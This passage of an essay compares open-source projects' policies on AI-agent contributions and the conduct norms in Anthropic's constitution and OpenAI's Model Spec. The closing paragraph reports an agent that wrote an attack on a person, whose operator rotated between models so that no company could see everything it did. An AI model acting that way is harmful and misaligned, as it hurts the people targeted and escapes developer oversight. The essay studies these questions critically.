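webpack's rule is easier to test, because a reviewer can ask the contributor a question. It also limits quantity without setting a cap. If reading a submission properly takes 20 minutes, one person can vouch for at most 24 in an eight-hour day, however many the agent writes. In Surden's terms, webpack has rebuilt a latent barrier on purpose, and has chosen one that permits nearly all the good uses. It fails when contributors don't do the reading and paste the reviewer's questions into a chatbot. NumPy's *AI Policy* allows AI-generated code on similar terms but prohibits contributors from generating their comments and descriptions with AI, which closes part of this gap if reviewers can spot the violations.

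silx's *Policy on generative AI*, from a scientific software project that follows NumPy, comes closest to a rule fitted to its purpose. It allows disclosed AI use in general and forbids it for tasks marked as easy, since their value is "for a human to learn by doing". It forbids fully autonomous submissions as well, on the separate ground that contributors must understand what they submit. The first rule would make sense even if agents wrote flawless code. The second might need another look if agents could explain their code better than most people can.

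In late February, Matteo Golin called a vote on the mailing list of Apache NuttX, an operating system for small devices, on whether to copy Matplotlib's policy. Jehudi, another participant, suggested a purely behaviour-based rule that would drop the blanket ban on agents and penalise people who use them to post low-value contributions. This would leave room for good contributions, but somebody has to review a contribution to learn that it is low-value. Each bad agent can therefore waste a reviewer's time at least once, and an operator who can replace an account in five minutes can keep doing it. Jehudi's rule would work much better in a project that made new accounts harder to get.

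Even projects that exclude agents usually keep their own automation. The Carpentries, an educational charity, prohibits agents from contributing under its *Generative AI Contributions Policy* because they act without human approval and pose a security risk. The policy exempts the charity's own scripts, which follow fixed steps. This distinction is reasonable because the staff decided in advance what the scripts would do, but it may become harder to maintain as more ordinary tools include language models.

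### Norms that developers write into models

A project's rules only help if an agent reads and follows them. Developers can influence agents much earlier by training norms of conduct into the models.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks the model to consider how a conscientious and capable professional would act in its position, and then to adjust for how Claude differs from a human professional. Claude often can't check who it is talking to or pause to ask a colleague, and many people work hard to trick it. It also talks to far more people than any professional could. Because every copy of a model has the same weights (the numbers that training produces), the copies tend to make the same choices and the same mistakes.

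This turns a single choice into something like a policy. Consider a skilled programmer who comes across a beginner task and wonders whether to take it. One programmer's decision affects one task. If 1,000 programmers each face such a decision and 5% of them misjudge it, about 50 beginners lose out. Now suppose that 1,000 agents built on the same model face it. If the model tends to treat the label "good first issue" as an invitation, nearly all of the agents will take the task, and close to 1,000 beginners will lose out across projects that have never heard of one another. If it tends to read the label correctly, hardly any will. People's errors are scattered and partly cancel out, but a model's errors mostly point the same way. (The match isn't perfect, because operators give their agents different instructions and there is some randomness in what a model writes.)

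Taking this one task would probably do no harm, but the model should consider what would happen if every copy in a similar position did the same. Anthropic recommends a similar exercise for conversations, in which Claude imagines everyone who might plausibly send a given message and looks for the response that would be best across the whole group.

Correlation also has a benefit, since a developer who corrects this habit in a model corrects it in every copy. That could protect small projects that have never written an AI policy. But it also lets a few companies decide how models behave in thousands of communities without asking any of them.

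OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, gives the model's own judgement a smaller role. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, but that the company doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. Instead, the models should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even where some people would disagree with the result. OpenAI cites human autonomy and intellectual freedom as its reasons.

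The difference matters to a project like matplotlib, because its maintainers are not in that chain. If a user tells an agent to find bugs and submit fixes, the project's contributing guide is only information about where the agent is working. A sensible agent would still follow the guide, but for the user's sake, since few users want their work rejected. Anthropic's professional is supposed to show the maintainers some consideration anyway, as a good contractor does for a client's neighbours. That is better for maintainers if the model judges well, but if it judges badly, every copy may make the same mistake. OpenAI's approach leaves more of the decision to users, whose mistakes are more varied, though copies of its models also share the same defaults.

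Communities will also want to know what to expect of an agent. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, objects that Anthropic's document is written primarily for Claude and underplays its effects on people, whereas OpenAI intends the Model Spec mainly for human readers. A moderator who wants to predict an agent's behaviour would probably find a document written for people easier to use. How well either document predicts behaviour depends on the agent's training, which a moderator can't inspect.

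Neither document would necessarily have restrained MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh believes that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if asked on their websites. But OpenClaw agents run on both commercial and freely available models, and their operators choose the personality. This operator also rotated between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.
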